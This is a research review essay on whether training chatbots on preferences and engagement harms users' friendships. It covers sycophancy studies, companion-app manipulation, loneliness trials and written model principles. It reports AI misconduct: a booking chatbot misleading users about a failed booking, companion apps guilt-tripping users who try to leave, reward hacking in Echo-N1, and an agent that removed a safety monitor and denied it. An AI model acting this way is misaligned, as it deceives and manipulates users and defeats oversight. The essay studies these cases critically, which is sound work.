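Defenders of comparisons can fairly say that engagement is not a considered preference. Chai didn't ask users which reply was better, so the problems with training on conversation length are not evidence against asking people to compare replies. The same defence partly applies to a thumbs-up that someone gives in anger.

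The distinction between engagement signals and preference comparisons is harder to apply to real products, because companies combine different signals. Meta chose hearts as a training signal partly because they predicted retention, and in GPT-4o's training, users' ratings partly offset the main reward signal. Some comparisons also favour flattery, as those from Chatbot Arena did. So comparisons have some failures of their own, even though the failures of engagement signals aren't evidence against them.

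It helps to separate three faults that can each lead a chatbot to send Ana the wrong reply.

| Fault | What happens | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proxy | Raters prefer B, but the reward model gives A the higher score | Yes, though slowly |
| Manipulable judge | The reply misleads Ana, and she approves of something she would otherwise reject | No |
| Wrong aim | The signal correctly records what Ana enjoys or how long she stays, which is not what is good for her | No |

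The curves of Gao and colleagues describe only faulty proxies. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a faulty proxy in the training of a companion chatbot. The researchers wanted to reward replies that sounded human, but a reward model that saw each reply without the surrounding conversation led to replies that had a human style and made no sense in context. They call this reward hacking and dealt with it by including the conversation in the training data.

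The booking chatbot exploited a manipulable judge, since users would not have approved of its reply if they had known the booking had failed. The therapy users knew what the chatbot was encouraging them to do and rewarded it anyway, so the mistake there was to treat their approval as the aim. They were also unusually easy to influence, so the two faults can occur together. Chai's case involves a wrong aim if the company meant to benefit its users, but the signal worked as intended if the company only wanted to keep them.

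Someone who, like Harsanyi, defines welfare in terms of informed preferences can accept all of this. Informed people would not prefer a false booking, and Harsanyi never proposed conversation length as a measure of welfare.

### How much is due to thinness?

A thin record can make a proxy faulty. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset make sound claims, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may learn that agreement is good in general. Something similar happened in the example where all of Ana's plans in the training data were sensible. If raters had recorded that they chose a reply because the plan was sensible, the model would have been less likely to reward agreement with a foolish one.

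Thinness doesn't explain the other two faults as well. If Ana wrote a paragraph about why she liked reply A, she might say that it took her side and made her feel better. Her paragraph would contain much more information than a click, but a chatbot trained on it could become an even better flatterer. Similarly, if a chatbot deceived a user about a booking, she could explain in detail why she was pleased.

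The three datasets also suggest that other causes matter. All three record people's choices between replies, but the preference for agreement with mistaken claims about morals or relationships ranges from −2.3 to +23.4 points. Differences in thinness can't easily explain that range. More likely causes are who made the choices and what they thought they were doing, although the conversations also differed.

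Detailed criteria can carry the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for supportiveness told the grader to reward replies that "validate their views". They trained a small model on each of 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage flattery, and then on its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the values and 36.9% with their opposites. Another 20 values, picked at random, had mixed effects. So using a thick word in the instructions doesn't guarantee a better signal, because much depends on how the instructions describe it.

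An experiment could measure the contribution of thinness directly. For each of many quarrels, raters would choose between replies, say whether each reply was fair to the absent friend, and explain their choice. Researchers would then train one reward model on the choices alone and another on everything the raters recorded. The first model should get extra comparisons that took as long to collect as the additional answers did, or the second might do better simply because it had more data. A separate group of raters should only choose, in case having to give reasons changes people's choices.

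The researchers would next train chatbots against both reward models, gently at first and then harder, and ask people who know both friends to judge the replies. If harder training worsened only the replies of the chatbot trained on choices alone, the cause would be the thinness of that training signal. If both chatbots got worse at the same point, the cause would more likely be the raters or what the researchers had asked them to judge. Repeating the experiment with users' immediate ratings, and then with the same users' ratings a month later, would show how much of the damage comes from asking people while they are still upset.

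## Whether the replies and companions people prefer are good for their relationships

Ana might enjoy reply A and still call her friend the next morning. If most people did that, flattery would be a fairly minor fault in a chatbot. Since 2025, several research groups have had people talk to chatbots and then report how they felt about the other people in their lives. The shortest study took under half an hour, and in the longest, researchers followed up with users of a companion app after a year.

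### What agreement does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. The study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. It included only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, eleven models available in 2025 sided with the poster 51% of the time.

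They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written such a post, and read a reply that either defended them or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right", after a flattering reply | Willingness to repair the relationship |
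|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People discussing their own conflicts rated themselves about one point more in the right on the seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a detectable difference to either rating.

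In the earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants also rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use the same model again. They called the flattering model "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants said this of the critical one, even though its replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. Training on these participants' ratings would therefore have favoured the replies that made them less willing to apologise.

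The choice of comparison limits what these results show. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues told one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Neither model's replies resembled reply B, which asks about the friend. The difference between the groups may have arisen because flattery made people stubborn, because criticism made them contrite, or both. People can also be expected to prefer a defender to an accuser. Nobody knew who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of them may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the conversation and did not find out whether anyone made the call.

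*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, between a flattering chatbot and a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. So part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may have come from their accusing model. However, the two studies measured different things, since Ana could feel more in the right without blaming her friend more.

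Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, then choose one to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) chose the flattering one. Those who did were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Liking and wanting

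Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to seek it out or continue). The two usually go together, but someone may keep checking her phone even though she enjoys it less and less.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether how much people like a chatbot and how much they want it diverge over weeks of conversation. They made an open model more or less relationship-seeking by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The relationship-seeking versions joked, spoke of feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user, while the relationship-avoiding versions were cold and formal. A representative sample of 2,028 UK adults talked to randomly assigned versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

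After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because engagement ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the others. People did not rate either kind as more helpful.

Participants with relationship-seeking versions showed more attachment, reporting more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average. This sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Participants felt less understood over time, and this decline was steeper for the relationship-seeking versions, although those versions still scored higher on average.

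Companies mostly collect preferences about single conversations, which is when relationship-seeking chatbots appeal most, so the ratings overstate how much people will approve of them later. Ratings collected after a month would be more accurate, but they would still favor relationship-seeking chatbots, and strong training magnifies small differences. Asking a different question might help more than waiting, since people who rated *helpfulness* showed no preference for these chatbots even on the first day.

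Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to want the AI more while liking it less. Ratings fluctuate, so some people would fit this description whatever they talked to, and the difference between versions of the AI is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the relationship-seeking version was combined with emotional conversations, there was one more for every 11.

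"Wanting" in this classification means sadness at parting, which need not be unhealthy. Ana's twenty-year friendship is surely less exciting than in its first month, but she would be much sadder to lose it now. Kirk and colleagues accept this point about human relationships. They are worried because attachment to the chatbot grew while people felt less understood. That concern is reasonable, though four weeks is a short time to judge a friendship.

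The trial found no benefit to psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection. Relationship-seeking versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations and social health by 0.04, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. Large effects in either direction over a month are unlikely. But these figures compare one kind of chatbot with another, so they don't show whether people would have been better off without one. The researchers also followed people who had only a single conversation, but did not assign them at random.

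Flattery may wear off more slowly than friendliness does. In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had people in the US discuss personal problems with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. Perhaps people tire sooner of a machine that talks about its feelings than of one that agrees with them. If so, we shouldn't expect reply A to lose its appeal as the relationship-seeking versions did.

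In the same study, 1,364 people rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.51 in the flattering group and 5.70 in the neutral group, though both groups spent about as much time with other people. People in the neutral group felt more understood by those in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the flattering group the gap was only 0.13. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, Ana could come to find her friend less satisfying even though her friend had not changed.

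### Staying after goodbye

What users want can also differ from what they like in the few seconds after they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps, which offer AI characters as friends, partners or confidants. Each farewell came from a fixed list and followed four short exchanges in which GPT-4o wrote the user's side. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at something she would miss, and some had the character grab her arm. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, so the rate for all 1,200 farewells was 31%.

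Because a machine wrote the user's messages, the audit doesn't show how often real users receive such replies. It also doesn't show that training on a reward signal caused them. The rate ranged from 59% for PolyBuzz to 13.5% for Chai, the company that had trained its chatbots on whether users kept talking. Chai may have changed its methods since then, but its low rate suggests that other causes matter too. For example, a company might give its chatbot written instructions to be clingy, or a popular character might be possessive by design.

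De Freitas and colleagues tested these replies on 1,161 US adults, who said goodbye to a chatbot after a 15-minute conversation and received either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies. The most effective reply hinted that the chatbot had one more thing to say. People who read it sent another 3.6 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after an ordinary farewell. The researchers describe this as up to 14 times more engagement. The multiple is large partly because people rarely wrote anything after an ordinary farewell. The extra time they spent was more modest, at 98 seconds compared with 16.

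Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain either. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

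A minute and a half is not much time to take away from friends. The experiment matters more because it shows that engagement signals can rise when people are not enjoying themselves and have already said they want to leave.

Also tracking how many users quit might solve only part of the problem. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewells from an imaginary app. On a 100-point scale of wanting to quit, they averaged 74 after the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, 70 after it pleaded, and 46 after a neutral goodbye. They averaged 43 after the hint, not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. If real users behave the same way, a company that tracked both measures would learn to stop the pleading but keep the hint.

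### Time with an app and time with people

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked for effects over a much longer period. They surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that AI companions displace human company.

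They estimated the size of this path by multiplying its two links. Users whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people than average. Each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. The product is about −0.02, so even if the path is causal, a one-standard-deviation increase in intensity of use lowers well-being through it by about 0.02 standard deviations. Initial intensity of use did not directly predict later well-being.

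The causal path may also run in a different direction. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't show that heavier use came before seeing fewer people. Clara, who lost touch with her friends before she took up a companion app, would give answers that fit the displacement theory, even though the app didn't replace her friends. A long illness could also lead someone to see fewer people, talk to chatbots more and feel worse. The model adjusts for how people felt at the start, which helps account for long-standing unhappiness but not for events during the year. It estimates how strong the links are assuming the researchers have the causal directions right, but it can't test that assumption.

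Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not return, mainly because about 60% of the original sample were no longer active on the website that had recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use. The researchers adjusted for this by estimating how likely each person was to return, but this kind of adjustment depends mostly on what people reported in the first survey. The app would look worse than it was if users who made new friends that year lost interest in surveys, and better if those most absorbed in the app dropped out.

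Some experimental evidence suggests that chatbots can reduce human contact, though it doesn't come from companion apps. Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness, and the effect was still present two weeks after people resumed using AI. Since 84% of participants used AI mainly for productivity, loneliness probably fell because they asked other people for help instead. If so, even a chatbot with an excellent grasp of friendship could make people a little lonelier by doing the small favours that friends and colleagues used to do for each other. The evidence is only moderately strong, though, and participants knew whether they had given up AI.

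### Relief from loneliness

Companion apps can also make people less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seems to be that users felt heard. The relief recurred throughout a week of daily use but did not build up from day to day.

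De Freitas also describes a six-week trial in which college students used a companion designed for wellness. Compared with students who had no app, they improved in well-being, became less lonely, and felt more connected to their university. The last result is encouraging because it suggests a companion can help people feel closer to a human community. But the comparison group received nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from regularly doing something for one's well-being.

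UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes another trial, in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. The lead researcher, Ruo-Ning Li, had expected the chatbot to help about as much as a fellow student, and the team had registered its plan in advance, as Li notes in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*.

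De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person first, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both are fair criticisms of the trial as a test of chatbots, but the possibility of meeting in person is part of what a fellow student offers. New students are also unusually keen to make friends, so a randomly chosen stranger might help a lonely 60-year-old less.

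Users often describe times when no friend was available. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people who used AI companions. One talked to an AI at two in the morning about worries that felt too repetitive to take to friends again. An autistic user who tended to overshare felt safer telling some things to an AI. A recently divorced user dealt with over a hundred people a day at work but missed deeper conversation. Over time, some participants came to rely on their companions more, while others used them less. Eom and Renner recruited through Reddit forums about AI companions, so their sample probably underrepresents people who had tried one and disliked it.

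At two in the morning, the realistic alternative to the app may be lying awake, and the app may well be better. But if Laurence Thomas is right that friends become close by confiding in each other, someone who always confides in an app on her worst nights gives her friends fewer chances to become close to her. The interviews can't show how often this happens.

People also seem able to feel close to a chatbot and remain lonely. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) divided 467 users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more the relationship satisfied people's need to feel cared for and connected, but loneliness differed only slightly between the groups. This was a single survey, so it is unclear whether the companions failed to relieve loneliness or whether lonelier people formed closer bonds and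 then felt somewhat better.

### Losing a companion

In 2023, the companion app Replika removed a feature for erotic role-play. In a study that De Freitas describes, Replika users then expressed more sadness and a stronger sense of loss in their Reddit posts than ChatGPT users did after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn it more than any other technology in the survey, though less than a pet.

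In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when companies closed or changed a companion. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately in the related Reddit communities. But unless users had lost access altogether, the researchers included only events with evidence that users had reacted badly, which makes the average rise less informative. Their comparison between events is more useful, and it shows that several kinds of distress rose more when a change removed features the relationship depended on.

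Grief shows that people were attached, but not that the attachment was good for them, since people can also grieve for a friend who turns out to have been false. Some users miss their companions deeply, which seems to meet one of Reichlin's conditions for being desirable. Another condition is lasting satisfaction, and the fading ratings in the trial by Kirk and colleagues cast doubt on whether companions meet it.

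The reactions do resemble friendship in one respect, because users don't treat their companions as replaceable. Do and colleagues cite a study of 58 users of an app called Soulmate, many of whom compared its closure to a death. Yet some tried to recreate the same companion on another platform, which few people would think of doing after a friend died. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 companion users talked to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, they had begun to perceive it similarly to their own companions. So some of what people value in a companion may come from how they approach chatbots in general. But they still might not accept the new chatbot in place of their companion, just as Ana wouldn't exchange her friend for someone she saw as equally kind.

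### What would settle it

The studies disagree partly because they compared chatbots with different things.

| Study | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness experiments that De Freitas reviews | Up to a week | YouTube, a journal or a stranger | Immediate relief, similar to talking to a stranger |
| UBC | Two weeks | A fellow student or a journal | Less relief than from the student, no more than from the journal |
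| Kraut and Yang | Two weeks, then two more | Giving up AI for only one day | Less lonely after the longer break |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | A neutral chatbot | Less satisfied with other people, no less time with them |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | A relationship-avoiding chatbot | More attached, no better social health |
| Wellness trial that De Freitas describes | Six weeks | No app | Less lonely, closer to the university |
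| Zhang and colleagues | About a year | None assigned at random | Heavier users saw fewer people |

Some of these results are compatible, since a chatbot can relieve loneliness every evening without making someone less lonely over the month. The two trials with students are harder to reconcile, since one found lasting benefits from a companion and the other found none. The wellness companion may have been better designed, or it may have looked better because the trial compared it with no intervention. The findings of Ibrahim et al. and Zhang et al. on time with other people also seem to conflict, but three weeks may be too short for a friendship to lapse.

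None of these trials asked people which chatbot they preferred and then tested whether that chatbot was better for *them*. A trial could do this by having everyone try two unlabelled chatbots, one that takes the user's side and one that asks about the other person, and choose between them. It would then randomly assign each person to use the first chatbot, use the second, text a human peer for the same amount of time, or do none of these. If people who preferred the first chatbot had better friendships after using it than people who preferred it but were assigned the second, their preference would have been good evidence of what was good for them. If their friendships were worse, a company would know that such preferences are misleading, and by how much.

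The trial should last at least six months, because ratings were still changing when the study by Kirk and colleagues ended. The researchers should then follow people for another six months without the chatbot, and pay them enough that they stay in touch. The effects may be small, and to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, the trial would need nearly 1,600 people in each of the four groups. Adjusting for how people felt at the start could reduce this number. The trial should include people like Clara, who have few friends to lose and might gain the most from a human peer.

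Participants' own reports would not be enough, since a flattering chatbot might teach Ana that her friendships are fine or that her friends are hopeless. With everyone's permission, the researchers should also ask participants' friends how often they see each other, who called after the last quarrel, and whether they would turn to each other in trouble. People who have heard both sides should judge which friendships were worth repairing, because a count of repaired quarrels would leave out the good a chatbot does if it helps Ana leave a friend who has been using her for years.

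## Whether written principles and richer feedback keep more of friendship

A company can't interview its users' friends before every training run, so it needs a workable idea of friendship from the start. People who think richer signals would fix the problem argue that the company's language model has already learned one from human writing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such models can often use evaluative adjectives correctly and seem to recognise what one sentence implies about another. If so, the company only has to get the chatbot to apply what it has already learned about concepts such as loyalty, and a page of instructions might do that better than millions of choices between replies.

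This would explain how a short text can convey so much. Anyone who knows the language can apply the seven-word principle "Be fair to people who aren't present" to quarrels that no rater has seen.

### Knowing the word and using it

Some evidence suggests that models don't apply everything they have learned about thick concepts. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent four models messages from imaginary users who treated them as companions. When a user said that the chatbot was growing or learning, all four correctly explained their technical limits. When a user was becoming emotionally dependent, they set boundaries much less reliably, and their replies sounded much the same whether the user described a casual friendship or an intense attachment. A model that can explain its limits in one conversation can presumably do so in another, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain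 the inconsistency.

The same doubt applies to the eleven chatbots that took the poster's side in about half of the Reddit disputes where the forum had blamed the poster. They may have misjudged the disputes, or been able to judge them correctly but agreed with the poster anyway. Researchers could find out by showing a model the same post rewritten as a story about two strangers. If the model blamed the poster only in that version, it had the concept, but training had taught it not to apply the concept to the person it was talking to.

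Other failures look more like a lack of skill. Zhang and colleagues, who built the companion chatbot Echo-N1, found that leading models were bad at telling whether a person or a machine had written a sentence. When the team used such a model as a grader, the score kept rising while the chatbot produced strange replies. When a model revised replies it had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for empathy, it often made them less coherent or less empathetic, so the team stopped revising good replies. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may well do better. But "empathetic" is a thick word, and a model that can recognise an empathetic reply but makes it worse by revising it has only part of the skill a friend has.

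### Putting the principles in writing

The most direct way to use a model's knowledge is to write down how it should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model that acts with care considers the situation of the people it affects, follows the norms of the social or professional setting, and does dependable work.

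The people affected include Ana's friend, who has no say when Ana or a rater chooses between replies A and B. Otherwise, this care is more like a good family doctor's than a friend's, since it requires neither affection nor a shared history.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage close to Ana's case. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". A user might regret sending an angry email, for example, or might see on reflection that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". The model may raise such points and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. For Ana, this suggests something like reply B, followed by help with a message ending the friendship if she still wants to send one. Harsanyi's informed preferences still matter here, but the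 chatbot asks Ana about them instead of correcting her preferences for her.

Ana could still get reply A by asking for it. Newsroom America reports that users can tell the model to take a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer this wish merely from what it thinks they want to hear. Users can change some other defaults implicitly. In an example from the previous version of the Spec, a user who asks for a realistic pirate also permits swearing (OpenAI, 2025). Under the new rule, Ana's anger does not implicitly permit flattery.

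In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic wants Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. Claude can give emotional support to people who turn to it, but should also care that they have other people to turn to. Whether reliance is acceptable depends largely on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and objects that OpenAI has removed or cut back "kindness" and "love humanity" as if they were matters of style.

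Training still has to make the model act on a written value. OpenAI's contractors once worked from written guidance, and some graders now compare replies with a full constitution, but in both cases the training signal is the verdict. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, as it also said of the 2025 version, and that it is exploring new training methods and will share the results later. Honesty was already a familiar idea at OpenAI when, a week before the update, the company described an agent that had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

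OpenAI has gone further with one narrower concept. In 2025 it began to treat emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a safety risk, and clinicians helped it define "unhealthy attachment", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. It then built tests for emotional reliance around conversations that its existing models had handled poorly. "Unhealthy attachment" both describes and evaluates, so it is a thick concept, and it now has a definition, a training goal and a test. This concept would help if Ana wrote that she no longer needed friends because she had the chatbot, but it is less relevant to her quarrel.

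### Asking people what they pay attention to

The company can collect values from the public instead of having its staff write them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman devised a method for this called Moral Graph Elicitation. All three also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, which describes the method as follows.

A language model interviews each participant about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Many people begin with a verdict or a slogan. The interviewer asks what they would pay attention to when wording a reply. Some who had wanted ChatGPT to tell the girl not to have an abortion, citing the Bible, turned out to care whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. The method counts a criterion as a value only if people use it to choose and it is "not merely instrumental".

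Participants then judge whether following one value instead of another would make someone wiser in that situation. These judgments link the values into a graph, and an algorithm finds the values people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

In Ana's case, the interviews might produce three values: making her feel defended, leaving room for her friend's side, and helping her act in a way she will stand by later. If most participants thought that someone grew wiser by moving from the first to the second, and from the second to the third, the third would rank highest. The order could be different for a message from a woman whose friend frightens her, because participants make these judgments about particular situations.

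The 89% shows that people accept the procedure, which matters for a company that doesn't want to impose its own ideal of friendship. It doesn't show that the winning values are wise, or that a chatbot trained on them would answer Ana any better. The method also doesn't cover how to use the values to write or select replies. *Full-Stack Alignment* warns that in long conversations with an AI, it becomes hard to tell what users would have said themselves from what the model suggested and they accepted. An interview about values has the same problem.

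The moral graph is an example of what the paper calls thick models of value, which restrict what counts as a value. Such a model could admit only things that are part of living well, which would exclude getting rich. It could require that a value come from a real practice, that it hold up from many people's standpoints, or that a new value improve on an old one. For instance, respect for the person one is talking to could improve on honesty and tact by helping to explain when each should come first if they conflict.

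Ana might similarly believe that friends remember birthdays and that friends forgive. "Friends pay attention to what is going on in each other's lives" explains why the forgotten birthday hurt, and also why she would excuse it if her friend's mother were dying. A chatbot that represented her value in this form would have a reason to ask about the friend. Nobody knows yet how reliably such a chatbot could be built, and the paper lists "still mostly theoretical" among the approach's problems.

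It also proposes a change outside the model. Intermediaries would bargain on behalf of large groups of users and pay AI companies according to their measured contribution to those users' lives, instead of paying for subscriptions. This addresses why companies want return visits in the first place. But somebody would have to measure whether Ana's friendships had improved, and the companies would have a strong incentive to influence the measurement.

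### Keeping the considerations apart

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people make decisions in three stages, which they call "Evaluate, Commensurate, then Decide". They are describing human decisions, not proposing a design for AI systems, but we can illustrate the stages with Ana's replies.

1. *Evaluate.* A separate procedure applies each concept. One judges how warm a reply is and another judges how fair it is to the absent friend.
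2. *Commensurate.* A further procedure weighs these judgments against each other for this situation, and it may leave two replies unranked if nothing settles the matter.
3. *Decide.* The last procedure picks an action that fits the ranking, gaps included.

An AI system could in principle infer people's concepts from their decisions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information. They suggest building a language model's approximate grasp of the concepts into the first stage, because language models in 2024 were still weak at reasoning with concepts made of several parts.

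The proposal differs most from an ordinary reward model in its second stage. We can extend the earlier toy example, which scored replies A and B, with two more replies. One is a gushing version of A, and the other sympathises with Ana and then asks about her friend.

| Reply | Warmth | Fairness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gushing version of A | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Sympathy, then a question | 3 | 2 | 5 |

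If we add the scores, the gushing reply wins. If fairness always comes first and warmth only breaks ties, B wins. If we choose the warmest reply that scores at least 2 for fairness, the one that sympathises and asks wins. I think most people would choose that one for a friend. The concepts and scores are the same in all three cases, so we need to decide how to combine the scores as well as name the right concepts.

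Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot on a reward that adds one point for sounding human and one for empathy. A language model judges empathy, reasoning in words about what the user needs before it gives a verdict. It awards the point only if the reply is better than a reference answer of middling quality. A model infers the user's needs from the conversation, and the annotator who first labelled that conversation checks the result. The researchers chose this method over asking users what they like because somebody who says she enjoys enthusiasm may want calm, practical advice under stress. They also worry that annotators would drift towards their own preferences. The trained chatbot has 32 billion parameters and beat a commercial rival, Doubao 1.5 Character.

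This is a much richer signal than a heart. In Ana's case, though, both components concern her side of the conversation, and accounting for her friend would require a separate one. The judge scores whether the reply meets Ana's emotional needs, and if it infers that tonight she needs someone to take her side, reply A could earn both points.

Adding scores also lets one virtue make up for the lack of another. The team avoided this when training the empathy judge itself by multiplying a score for the judge's reasoning with a score for whether its verdict was right, so a well-written argument for the wrong verdict earned nothing.

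### Asking again later

Ana knows more about reply A a month later than on the night. A company could wait until then to ask its question and use her answer as the reward. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and this would be one way to do it.

The main difficulty is that many other things happen to a friendship in the meantime. Suppose 70% of users who get reply A are on good terms with the friend a year later, and 75% of those who get B. Although that is a large effect for one reply, by the usual calculation the company would need about 1,250 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. About 200 choices would normally be enough to detect that 60% of raters prefer A. The company could run such a year-long test for a few important kinds of message, but hardly for every pair of replies, and it would probably have replaced the model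 before the results arrived.

A quicker method is to train another model to predict the later judgments. This would be an ordinary reward model and could make the same kinds of mistakes, but it would at least be predicting something closer to what is good for Ana. Judgments from users who, like Clara, have adapted to having no friends would still mislead it.

### Marking a chatbot on its boundaries

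*INTIMA* scores behaviour instead of satisfaction. Kaffee and colleagues searched a ChatGPT forum on Reddit for posts about companions and chose 53 detailed personal accounts. From these they listed user behaviours, such as naming the chatbot, grieving, or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 test messages for 31 of the behaviours. A typical message is "You're the only one who truly understands me."

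Another model, Qwen-3, rated each reply for traits that encourage companionship, such as flattery, human-like talk of feelings, attempts to keep the user talking, and suggestions that the AI is better than people. It also rated each reply for traits that maintain boundaries, such as refusing a human role, admitting its limits as a program, and referring the user to a professional or to other people.

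All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least. Few replies suggested that the AI was better than people. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist when users treated it as a friend or lover, but it was among the least likely to set boundaries when they disclosed loneliness, grief or mental distress. OpenAI's o3-mini set boundaries more often in those cases. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken just when users become more vulnerable, but their results support this better for some models than for others. Each model gave only one reply per message, and a single AI judge rated the replies.

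Ana's message is about a human friend, so it falls outside the test, but we can still try the labels on it. Reply B would score well for sending her back to a person. It might also lose marks for asking what the friend has been going through, because the definition of keeping users talking includes follow-up questions, which good friends often ask. A company that trained on these labels could end up with a chatbot that says in every message that it is only a program and that Ana should call somebody. *INTIMA* is more useful for checking a chatbot trained in some other way than for training one.

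### Whose reading of the text?

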